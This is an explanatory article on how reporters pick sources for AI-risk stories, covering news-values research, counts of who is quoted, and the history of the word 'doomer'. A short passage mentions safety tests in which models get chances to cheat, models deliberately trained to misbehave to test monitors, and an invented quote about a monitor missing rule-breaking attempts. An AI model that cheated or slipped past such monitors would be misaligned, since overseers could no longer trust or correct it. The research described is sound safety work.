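# How journalists choose sources on AI risk, and how the "AI doomer" became a stock media character

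## How reporters decide whom to quote

Journalism about AI risk covers the harm that advanced artificial intelligence might do. Much of it concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Like other science reporting, it depends on sources, the people and organisations that a reporter quotes, paraphrases or relies on. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction (other people usually apply the word), and "p(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Critics complain that the coverage has made a research field look like a quarrel between a few personalities. Judging that complaint requires some understanding of how reporters choose whom to quote, which scholars of journalism began studying decades before AI became front-page news.

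The same four names recur in stories about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, gives similar warnings. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has long argued that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill everyone.

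Most people who work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, spend their days on work that rarely gives reporters something to quote. Some write tests that give a model an opportunity to cheat, run them a few hundred times, and read the transcripts to see how often it cheated. Others train a small model to misbehave on purpose and check whether a monitoring program detects it. Interpretability researchers trace which internal activity in a network goes with which behaviour. Safety researchers also spend much of the week on broken code, or on experiments whose results disappeared when someone reworded a prompt. They usually produce a paper that reports a percentage and several reasons it may be unreliable.

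### From assignment to published quote

Suppose an editor asks a technology reporter at 11 a.m. for a 700-word story on a new warning about AI, due online by 4 p.m. Real reporters describe the same pressures.

Five hours is not long enough for a reporter to find an unknown researcher, check their standing and learn whether they can talk, so the reporter turns to existing contacts. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues interviewed British technology journalists for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), a factsheet on the academics who appear in AI news. They concluded that finding a new source takes time and may produce nothing usable, while someone who has already given a quick, interesting quote will probably give another. One journalist admitted that after finding a good talker "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long".

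Reporters next look at earlier coverage, which helps them avoid missing a popular story and gives them names and sometimes wording. A tabloid technology reporter told the interviewers about rewriting material that someone else had gathered, and called this "basically bridging the line with stealing". Any count of who gets quoted can therefore include several appearances that came from one interview.

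Journalists have been receiving more emails about AI, and one estimated that at least one email mentioning it arrived every day. Some of those interviewed firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Several at tabloids and online-only outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards subjects that had drawn readers before.

After the reporter files a draft, an editor may cut two of its three quotes. *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) draws on Ida Schultz's observation of Danish television journalists to argue that some people in a newsroom have more power than others, and that their judgement of what is newsworthy wins. Often a third person, who has never spoken to the source, writes the headline.

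### News values and their critics

News values are the qualities that make editors judge an event or a quote worth publishing. Journalists tend not to spell them out. Harcup and O'Neill report that journalists typically answer "Because it just is!" when asked why something is news.

Galtung and Ruge, two peace researchers in Oslo, made the classic attempt to explain how events abroad become news at home in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They derived eight factors by comparing news selection to a listener who turns a radio dial through many stations and stops at a signal that is strong, clear and meaningful. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds in the time between two issues of the paper (frequency), is big enough (threshold), has one plain meaning (unambiguity), is culturally close or relevant to the audience (meaningfulness), matches what people expect or want (consonance)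 and is still rare or unforeseen (unexpectedness). It also helps if the subject is already in the news (continuity) or balances the rest of the page (composition). Galtung and Ruge added four factors that they thought held at least in the "northwestern corner of the world": elite nations, elite people, events that a reporter can present as the actions of particular people, and bad consequences.

In the simplest version of the theory, an event scores one point for each of twelve factors it meets, and a higher score makes publication more likely. No single factor is necessary. If publication required six points, 924 different combinations of factors would score exactly six, and Galtung and Ruge thought this variety might explain why the public does not notice the pattern. An event that is weak on one factor must be stronger on another, so an accident with no human culprit has to be worse to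 be reported.

Galtung and Ruge also proposed that the features that get an item selected are then accentuated, and that selection and accentuation happen again at each step between event and reader. A long, heavily qualified interview can therefore shrink to a single alarming sentence without anyone along the chain intending to mislead. The frequency factor bears on AI safety too. In Galtung and Ruge's example, the construction of a dam goes unreported until the inauguration, and research consists almost entirely of similarly gradual work.

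Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, applied the twelve factors to 1,276 lead stories that three British dailies published in March 1999, and found them hard to use. It was hard to tell whether an event was unambiguous or the reporter had simply learned to write an unambiguous opening. The category "elite people" included both the Spice Girls and the President of the United States, and many stories weren't about events. Harcup and O'Neill proposed ten values of their own, including celebrity (now separate from power), entertainment, good news and the newspaper's own agenda.

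For the later study, they applied those ten news values to 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news appeared in 442 of them (62%), surprise in 345 and entertainment in 332. As a result of the study, they expanded the list to fifteen, adding conflict (previously counted under bad news), exclusivity, drama, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability", the likelihood that people will pass a story on.

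A standard objection to lists of news values is that they describe what newspapers published and do not show why anyone chose it. Harcup and O'Neill accepted this in 2001, citing the media scholar John Hartley, who had looked at a seemingly obscure academic dispute that the press covered widely in the early 1980s. The reports made full use of personalities and bad feeling, but those values gave little clue to why editors had picked up the dispute. A count of published stories also leaves out everything that editors rejected. Caple and Bednarek (2013), in *Delving into the Discourse*, note that media scholars widely place news values outside the text, for instance in the minds of journalists, where they are hard to study by reading newspapers alone. Galtung and Ruge had acknowledged that the proper test was to watch journalists at work, and that they had no such data. *International News*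 (1974), a critique in the journal that had published their article, suggested that the whole theory might be impossible to disprove. If an event that is low on one factor may always make up for it on another, very few published stories could count against the theory.

The objection is sound, and it applies to AI coverage too. A list of news values can show that a prediction of extinction shares many features with published stories, but not that a given editor ran it because of those features. Establishing that requires interviews or newsroom observation, and even then luck plays a part in what runs, as when a planned story falls through and a discarded one replaces it.

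### Officials, familiar names and visible scientists

The oldest finding in research on news sources is that reporters rely on officials. Sigal's *Reporters and Officials* (1973) documented this at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and Bennett's *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* later treated it as well established that American media get most of their daily news from government. In one count of front-page sources, cited in course notes for the University of Oregon's *Introduction to US Politics*, government supplied 55% of sources overall and 60% in wire-service stories.

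Gans (1979), in *Deciding What's News*, studied two television networks and two news magazines and found that people who were already well known filled most of the domestic news. Gans also distinguished stories that journalists thought important, which could qualify through the government rank of the people involved, from those they thought merely interesting, which included role reversals. A pioneer of neural networks who comes to fear them is a role reversal, whether or not the fear is justified.

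Reporters covering a technical subject usually want an expert. Rae Goodell's book *The Visible Scientists* (1977) is the standard work on which experts become public figures. *Standing in the limelight* (1975), a *Physics Today* report on the dissertation behind the book, describes the method. In August 1972 Goodell asked a panel of 24, mostly science writers, to name the most visible scientists. They named 39, most often the biologist Barry Commoner (19 panelists) and Paul Ehrlich (14). Goodell also conducted 95 interviews. Most of the scientists on the list had first made a reputation in research. Once in public life, they talked about policy more than science and spoke for themselves rather than for any consensus of colleagues.

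*They never appear on TV ...* (Rödder, Guenther and Joubert, 2025) quotes Goodell's summary of the type as "relevant, controversial, articulate, colorful, and reputable as a scientist". Only the last of these depends on the quality of someone's research. Goodell worried that issues get distorted when a few scientists dominate the news, and wanted many more scientists to speak up and to say each time whether they spoke as authorities or as concerned citizens. William Shockley, who was on the list, shows why the difference matters. Shockley was a physicist and co-inventor of the transistor, but was notorious in those years for claims about race and intelligence.

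Nichols pointed out in *The public perception of science* (1977), a review of Goodell's book, that none of the scientists Goodell chose worked in industry. But the Reuters Institute factsheet found that many of the academics reporters now quote most on AI have strong company ties.

The visibility of such people is also easy to overrate. Rödder and colleagues used a February 2023 survey that asked 2,000 people in Germany and South Africa to name up to three visible scientists living in their country. Most named nobody, even after a pandemic that had put virologists on television every night. Respondents still described visible scientists much as Goodell had. The recurring experts in AI coverage may likewise be well known mainly to journalists.

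In *The types of visible scientists*, Olesk found that some Estonian researchers waited for reporters to call and could explain a project simply and engagingly, while others arranged media encounters themselves to serve a strategic aim. People who believe that a technology threatens everybody have an obvious reason to seek coverage themselves, and so do people who think that belief is doing damage.

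### Personalisation, conflict, balance and subsidy

Four terms from this literature describe what can happen to a subject on its way into print.

Personalisation means telling a story about an issue or institution as a story about individuals. Galtung and Ruge, who called it personification, gave five possible explanations, including a culture that credits events to free will and readers' need for someone to identify with. The most practical is that a story about a person needs only one interview, while a story about a structure takes many interviews and some data. But in their 2001 sample, Harcup and O'Neill found personalisation in only 417 of 1,276 stories, about a third, and judged that many stories which quoted a spokesperson were really about an organisation or an issue.

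A conflict frame presents an issue mainly as a clash between opposing people or camps. Reporters often combine it with personalisation, though they can write about two camps without naming anyone in them.

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion favors one. The textbook case is pairing a climate scientist with someone who denies that the climate is warming. The term is harder to apply to extinction by AI, because no measurement settles the matter and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, disagree about it. A reporter who quotes both has not obviously distorted the state of expert opinion.

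An information subsidy is ready-made material, access or money that makes a story cheaper for a newsroom to produce, such as a press release, an early copy of a report, an hour with a chief executive, or a grant that pays a reporter's salary. Harcup and O'Neill cite Sigurd Allern's argument that newsrooms are less likely to pursue expensive stories and that hard-pressed journalists readily take up subsidised ones. A subsidised story can be accurate, but the worry is that stories without a subsidy may go uncovered.

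### Two invented quotes

In this made-up example, two equally obscure researchers each give a newspaper an interview about the same large company's AI model. One reports mixed test results: "Our monitor caught 41 of 60 attempts to break the rules, but it missed most of the subtle ones, and we don't yet know why." The other predicts extinction: "If they keep building this, everyone on Earth will die." The table roughly scores both quotes on the fifteen values in the later list, though another reader might dispute the scores.

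| News value | Mixed test results | "Everyone will die" |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity (the paper's own interview) | Yes | Yes |
| Bad news | Arguable | Yes |
| Conflict | No | Yes |
| Surprise | No | Yes |
| Audio-visuals | No | No |
| Shareability | No | Yes |
| Entertainment | No | No |
| Drama | No | Arguable |
| Follow-up (subject already in the news) | Yes | Yes |
| Power elite (a large corporation) | Yes | Yes |
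| Relevance (groups familiar to the audience) | No | Arguable |
| Magnitude | No | Yes |
| Celebrity | No | No |
| Good news | Arguable | No |
| News organisation's agenda | No | No |

The prediction of extinction clearly meets eight criteria and the test result clearly meets three, and each arguably meets two more. The scores don't depend on whether either researcher is right or on how much work supports each statement.

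However, Harcup and O'Neill ask that a story satisfy at least one news value, and preferably more, so the test result also qualifies. Unlike Galtung and Ruge, they do not add the values up. Small changes can also alter a score considerably. If the tester added that the company released the model anyway, the quote would gain conflict and clearly count as bad news, although the experiment would be the same. If the other researcher repeated the prediction every month for three years, it would stop being surprising. A reporter for a specialist publication whose readers run their own monitors might drop the prediction and call the tester back to ask about the nineteen cases the monitor missed.

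## Who is quoted in news about AI

The people quoted in news stories about AI usually work for technology companies. Researchers have counted these sources several times since 2018 and found the same pattern each time. Most of the coverage they studied dates from mid-2023 or earlier, though, and they usually sorted sources by employer, which is a poor guide to what someone thinks about the risk of extinction from AI. The counts can therefore be used to test only part of the complaint that the press has turned AI safety into a quarrel.

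### Executives before academics

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles used a company's product, announcement or initiative as their news hook, and the products ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources and academia 17%. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the industry sources were mostly chief executives or other senior managers, and 12% of articles referred to Elon Musk.

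Older American research on political news found that government officials were the dominant sources in front-page stories. In the British sample of AI coverage, industry supplied about six times as many sources as government. In both cases, journalists may be calling whoever is in charge, which for AI would be the companies.

A year later, Brennen and colleagues examined how often reporters go back to the same person, which a percentage of unique sources doesn't show. They looked only at academics.

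### Ten scholars with most of the mentions

The 2019 Reuters Institute factsheet looks at news mentions of the 150 most cited AI scholars at British universities and the 150 most cited at American ones, based on citation counts from Google Scholar, an academic search engine. The search covered 34 British and 80 American news outlets, going back to 1980. A mention could be a quote or just a reference to the scholar's work.

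| Group of scholars | UK: share of news mentions | UK: share of citations | US: share of news mentions | US: share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned in the news | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited by other researchers | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with industry ties (20 in the UK, 29 in the US) | 56.6% | 15% | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Scholars never mentioned (61.7% in the UK, 56% in the US) | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 52.1% |

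Brennen and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is related to news mentions when the others stay the same. Industry ties predicted mentions better than anything else they tested. On average, scholars with such ties had about 35 times as many mentions as those without them in the UK and about 21 times as many in the US, though both estimates are very uncertain. A scholar's citation count had no detectable relationship with mentions.

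That last result suggests that once scholars are eminent enough to qualify as experts, further eminence doesn't bring them more calls from reporters. It can't show that reporters ignore scientific standing, because everyone in the sample was already among the most cited people in the field.

A company job may not be the cause of the press attention, either. Technology companies have large press offices, which must help. But they were also hiring prominent academics at the time, often into posts split with a university, so these scholars may already have been well known to the press. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory.

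A simpler explanation for the concentration is that reporters return to people who have proved good at giving quotes, and reuse quotes already published. Only twelve of the 300 scholars had more than thirty mentions, and those twelve account for 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of them had strong industry ties, ten were men and two were philosophers. One outlet had begun to record the gender of its sources because, its journalist said, "you always end up going back to certain people".

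A fairly small group of reporters also writes much of the coverage. Nguyen and Hekman counted 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets published over eleven years, and one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them (cited in Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*). If a few reporters each have a few favourite contacts, a small number of sources could easily dominate without anyone intending it.

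The 2019 count provides little information about the people the press now associates with AI risk. Of the four who recur in those stories, only Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, could have been in the sample. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hold posts at Canadian universities, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has never held a university post.

### "Experts" and "outside experts"

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), written for the website Tech Policy Press, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Barakat's full report, *Selective Perspectives*, found that people from civil society organisations made up 6% of those quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned. Musk and Sam Altman,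 the chief executive of OpenAI, came up often.

Barakat also looked at how the newspaper described its sources. Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another introduced a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". Sources from universities and non-profits typically appeared as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they had argued. Barakat means people who doubt the technology or its makers, not necessarily people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. In an article about competition with China, unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warned that the rivalry could hurt efforts to regulate AI. Another article covered a court's dismissal of a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that studies online hate. It quoted the group's chief executive and then turned to Musk's other lawsuits.

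The industry share partly reflects the subject, since a story about a Google product more or less has to quote Google. The sample also covers only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat's article does not give the number of stories. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman at the end of February 2024, which probably explains some of the attention to both men. The labels are harder to explain in these ways, because a newspaper could quote mostly company staff and still introduce a Berkeley professor as an expert.

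In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that news articles were more positive when only the developers or sellers of an AI tool discussed it. They studied 208 articles published by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. For each article, coders recorded whether the people cited had a direct stake in developing the AI product under discussion. This is a better test than looking only at their employers, because a university scientist can also be promoting a product. The link may not be causal, since short product stories may have both a single source and a positive tone for other reasons. Coverage in the three papers was generally cautious and dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculative futures.

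### More warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The researchers left out sites that require a subscription, so the sample excludes the three American papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

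The researchers used software to label each sentence about AI with "semantic frames", which are types of situation with standard roles. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, the software marks a Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The researchers could then check which frames became more common relative to the others.

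Warning frames roughly tripled as a share of the total, from 0.08% to 0.23%. Their number rose much faster, from 37 to 845, because there was so much more coverage. The share of frames for statements also grew, from 2.5% to 3.5%, as did the share for people in charge, such as chief executives and heads of government. Ryazanov and colleagues take this as a sign that experts and leaders were playing a bigger part in the coverage. But they did not check who was speaking, and some of the new "speakers" were chatbots. A Warning frame also doesn't have to involve extinction, as the example of the artists shows.

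Two people separately read 400 sentences that contained at least one danger-related frame, half from before the launch and half from after it. They marked whether AI was the source of the danger, was protecting someone from it, or was neither. The share of sentences in which AI was the source rose from 35% to 64% for one reader and from 31% to 67.5% for the other. Specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, contributed most. Broad or unspecified threats from AI came second and roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one reader and from 16% to 30.5% for the other.

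The growth in unspecified threats matters for coverage of existential risk. When an article reports that experts are worried about "the dangers of AI" without giving details, a reader may think of a rogue superintelligence or a faked voice on the phone, and the experts may have meant neither. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9% of AI articles, but their number rose from 15 to 100, so an ordinary newspaper reader would have come across the idea far more often.

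The sample ends on May 31, 2023, one day after the publication of a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. The sample therefore misses nearly all the coverage that followed the statement.

### How often extinction comes up

There are later data on which AI dangers the news covers, but not on who describes them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify 16,312 articles that reported harms or possible harms and to sort those harms into categories.

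About half of these (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, or roughly 1,180 articles, which is just under 3% of all the AI articles collected. This category was fairly broad, since it included loss of control that leads to war as well as human extinction. Environmental risks were the least common of the six categories reported, at 1.86%.

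Coverage of existential risk varied somewhat by region and politics. It accounted for 9% of the articles on harms in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and its share was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets covered it more than left-leaning ones (9.1% and 6.8%). In Oceania the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1%, but it was based on very few articles.

All these figures are approximate. The model's sorting scored 0.60 overall against human coding, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers kept only the categories in which the model correctly identified at least 70% of the cases. They also had to drop most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. Still, the model's errors would have to be enormous for extinction to be the main subject of AI news.

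The same three researchers compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), this time with categories that the model applied much more accurately. Of the American articles on harms, 20% fell into the category for safety failures and limitations of AI systems. This category included chatbots with weak safeguards as well as extinction, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about the weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about mass harm, extinction or loss of control over civilisation.

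Partisan differences were clearer in the coverage of misuse, which appeared in 43.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harms. Some of those articles expressed fear that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning outlets worried about AI that promotes far-right conspiracy theories. Brennen and Nielsen had found a milder version of this split in Britain in 2018, when right-leaning outlets focused on economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones on ethics and discrimination.

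### Industry hype or panic

Two writers who looked at AI coverage as a whole reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Nielsen argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry leads the coverage and that reporters often take its claims at face value. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology coverage, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that frightening stories have far outweighed hopeful ones.

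Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, co-authored both of its counts, which make up much of the evidence. The rest includes a Canadian study, which found that coverage included few critical voices and tended to treat AI as business news, and a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. These studies are systematic and cover many articles, but Nielsen concedes that they mostly predate the boom in generative AI.

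Weiss-Blatt relies on more recent but thinner evidence, including an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which just 13% concerned positive uses of AI. Nielsen also cites early work on British headlines, apparently the same study, and allows that it may be closer to Weiss-Blatt's view. Weiss-Blatt's other evidence includes anecdotes about readership. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios, with a headline quoting Yudkowsky, had five times as many readers as its companion piece on best cases. An essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

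Weiss-Blatt also interviewed journalists who cover AI. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said congratulating a company holds nobody to account. That is a reasonable defence of negative coverage, as long as it is true.

The readership figures measure what people clicked on, not what newspapers mostly printed. If one article in thirty mentions extinction and that article goes to the top of the website, a count of articles will make the coverage look calm even though readers remember it as alarming. A headline that isn't about a helpful use of AI could also be about exam cheating or a lawsuit rather than doom.

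Both readings can hold in a moderate form. The figures from Allaham and colleagues contradict the strong version of the panic thesis, that extinction dominates AI news. Nielsen's description of the coverage as generally positive fits the years before ChatGPT better than the months after it, when AI was much more often the source of danger in the sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues coded. Even for 2021 and 2022, Vicsek and colleagues found more caution in the big American newspapers than Nielsen's account suggests.

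Both writers also object to reporters repeating claims without checking them. Nielsen's complaint is about companies' promises, while Weiss-Blatt's is about warnings of catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt adds that reporters don't explain which movements and donors back the people giving the warnings. A newsroom with one afternoon for a story could easily repeat both kinds of claim unchecked.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit offer a third reading, based on coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more doubt and conflict than the word "hype" implies, and frequent comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. But the newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the big technology companies. On this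 account, even a frightening article can help a company if it gives readers the impression that nobody could stop the technology.

The counts also don't separate industry sources from people warning about AI, because some of the best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk has warned about AI for years while investing in it. If a reporter quotes either of them on the end of humanity, a coder who sorts sources by employer will record an industry source. An unknown share of Barakat's 67% could therefore be warnings.

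No known study has counted quoted sources by their view of existential risk, for 2024 to 2026 or any other period. Such a count would answer much of the question of who gets quoted. The closest work in subject is Horváthová (2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics on the language British news uses to present AI as an existential risk. Sorting the sources would be laborious because many quotes give no clue to the speaker's view, so a coder would have to look up what each person had said elsewhere. The coder would also have to decide how to classify people who have changed their minds, such as Hinton, who would need one code for his years at Google and another for the years since.

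## How "doomer" became a label for people worried about AI

Reporters often sort AI sources by their views on extinction when they call someone a "doomer", though researchers have not sorted sources this way. The word first referred to people who expected the end of cheap oil to bring down society, and it was in use for about fifteen years before it became common in AI news. It often suggests despair, which fits few of the people who now get the label.

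### From oil forums to climate change

In the mid-2000s, members of some internet forums were preparing for "peak oil", the point at which world oil production would begin its final decline. A Canadian newspaper reported in March 2008 that these forums used the word "doomer". The following February, *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) relayed a Toronto Star report on two survivalists that mentioned the "high priests of the doomer set". Five days later, a blogger who rejected peak oil theory used the word as a criticism. *395. OIL BULL FALTERING?* (Peak Oil Debunked, 2009) accused many doomers of predicting a dying economy and ever higher oil prices at the same time.

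Some people who worried about peak oil called themselves "doomers", and they could be quite practical. One ran a website that encouraged readers to adapt their houses and change their diets. A US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice told fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude". Others felt resigned and defeated.

In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan began posting a cartoon of Doomer, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". The name was a play on "boomer", and the cartoon was one of a series mocking different groups. A year later, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in a New Yorker essay, *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe. The dispute over the essay brought the word to people who had never seen the cartoon. Critics of climate doomers complained that they encouraged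 inaction. The climate scientist Michael Mann, for example, said the "doomist framing" of another widely read text would have the same effect as denying climate change.

The complaint that doomers have given up rarely applies to people worried about AI. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer by a group that wants to prevent AI catastrophes, says few people think extinction by AI is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is highly probable but still wants people to try to prevent it. A reader who knows the word from climate change could easily assume that he has given up.

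### The first uses about AI

Early uses of "doomer" in discussions of AI are hard to trace, because many are probably in forum comments and tweets. One appears in *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment*, a forum post from about late 2022. Its author, who had changed direction in life out of fear of AI, advised readers with the same fear to take care of themselves, since they would probably do more good if they didn't "become too doomer". Here the word describes a mood that worried people should avoid.

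By the following spring, "doomer" also described a belief. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, published on Astral Codex Ten on March 13, 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander treated being a doomer as a matter of degree. The post listed estimates by people who took AI risk seriously, ranging from 2% to more than 90%.

A month later, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that the media have spread panic about AI, used the word as an insult in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, an article for Techdirt. She accused several well-known people of making a business out of fear, and quoted Yann LeCun, who had called the rhetoric of AI doomers "dangerous and unethical". But that year in Berkeley, California, some people who worked on AI safety or funded it used the word among themselves without meaning it as an insult.

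The Atlantic was one of the first major outlets to put the word in a headline. On June 2, 2023, it published an article by Matteo Wong under two titles, *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* and *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023). The article was largely about company executives. It discussed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Sam Altman and hundreds of others had signed three days earlier, and described "the merchants of artificial intelligence" warning about their own products.

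### Headlines from 2024 to 2026

Later that year, reporters explained the boardroom dispute at OpenAI as a conflict between doomers and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster. In March 2024 the New Yorker printed Andrew Marantz's report on the two camps as *O.K., DOOMER*, a play on "OK boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders. The report opens in the Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, who is known for surveying AI researchers about the risk. It describes the air purifiers and the non-perishable food in the pantry before it explains what Grace does for a living. The stored food is a detail that would also have fit a 2009 story about people preparing for peak oil. In September 2026 CNN used the same joke in the headline *AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer' says one Trump official*.

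By then "doomer" could describe an event as well as a person. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) covered the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who objected to the word. Five days later, the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine used "doomerism" for the previous week's "AI scare" and other supposed threats to the world in its podcast episode *Doomerism is a Spiritual Disease* (2026). These headlines are only examples, and no known study has counted how often the word appears.

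Some outlets put the word in quotation marks to mark it as someone else's. Fortune did so in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), but not in the Coxon headline a year later. Axios also left them out of a September 15, 2026 headline, which referred to "Trump's war on AI doomers". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) quotes President Trump on a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", but none of its quotations from him contains the word "doomer". Axios seems to have supplied it, perhaps borrowing it from David Sacks, the venture capitalist and Trump adviser, whom the article also quotes using the word.

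### Who counts as a doomer

The word "doomer" covers people who disagree widely about the risk. Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed four names for people based on their p(doom), and AISafety.info lists them. The table matches these names with estimates collected by Astral Codex Ten in 2023 and by Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.

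| Bensinger's name | p(doom) | People whose estimates fit |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Below 2% | Possibly Yann LeCun, who gives no figure |
| AGI-wary | About 2–20% | Scott Aaronson, computer scientist (2%); Will MacAskill, philosopher (3%); Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) |
| AGI-alarmed | About 20–80% | Eli Lifland, forecaster (35%); Holden Karnofsky, grant-maker (50%) |
| AGI-grim | Above 80% | Eliezer Yudkowsky (over 90%); Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher (99.99%) |

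The estimates are rough and are not all answers to the same question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given 10–25%, which spans two of the bands. Still, the table shows that who counts as a doomer depends heavily on the threshold. If it is 5%, the median machine-learning researcher in Grace's survey is one, since Astral Codex Ten gives that figure as 5–10%. If it is 80%, the word applies to Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and few others.

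Journalists seldom state what threshold they are using. The Atlantic's *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (August 2025) called Yudkowsky a "prominent AI doomer", which is accurate on any definition, but it also applied the word to signatories of the 2023 statement, such as Altman and Bill Gates. The statement called on governments and others to treat extinction by AI as a global priority, and people could sign it while thinking that extinction was unlikely. Basu used "AI doomers" for a different mix of people, including company leaders who had urged restraint and regulation, which a person can support without expecting AI to kill anyone.

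People have used "doomer" inconsistently. In April 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked on social media whether someone was a doomer if, like him, they doubted that robots would take over the world but feared that a flood of convincing misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt said no. About a year later, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, divided people into "doomers" and "boosters" and gave the downfall of democracy through deepfakes as an example of something doomers predict, a description that might include Marcus. AISafety.info has also found the word applied to people who think AI is "doomed" to remain weak, which is close to the opposite of the usual meaning.

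The label also confuses a belief about risk with a view about policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may want companies to stop because they think 5% is far too high. Amodei's estimate is higher, and he runs a company that builds the models. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, described slowing AI down as the only policy on which doomers mostly agree. One reader wondered why the essay hardly mentioned AI safety research, since most doomers would surely agree on doing more of that too. The objection seems fair. A reporter who defines the group by its wish to slow AI down leaves out the people who spend their time testing models.

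### Arguments for and against the word

*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a 2023 forum post, makes the main case against the word. It argues that the label turns a conclusion, which a person might revise given new evidence, into part of that person's identity. The post draws on an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who thinks politics and religion produce useless arguments because people's identities are at stake. Once some people are doomers, others become "not-Doomers", and both groups begin to defend their own side.

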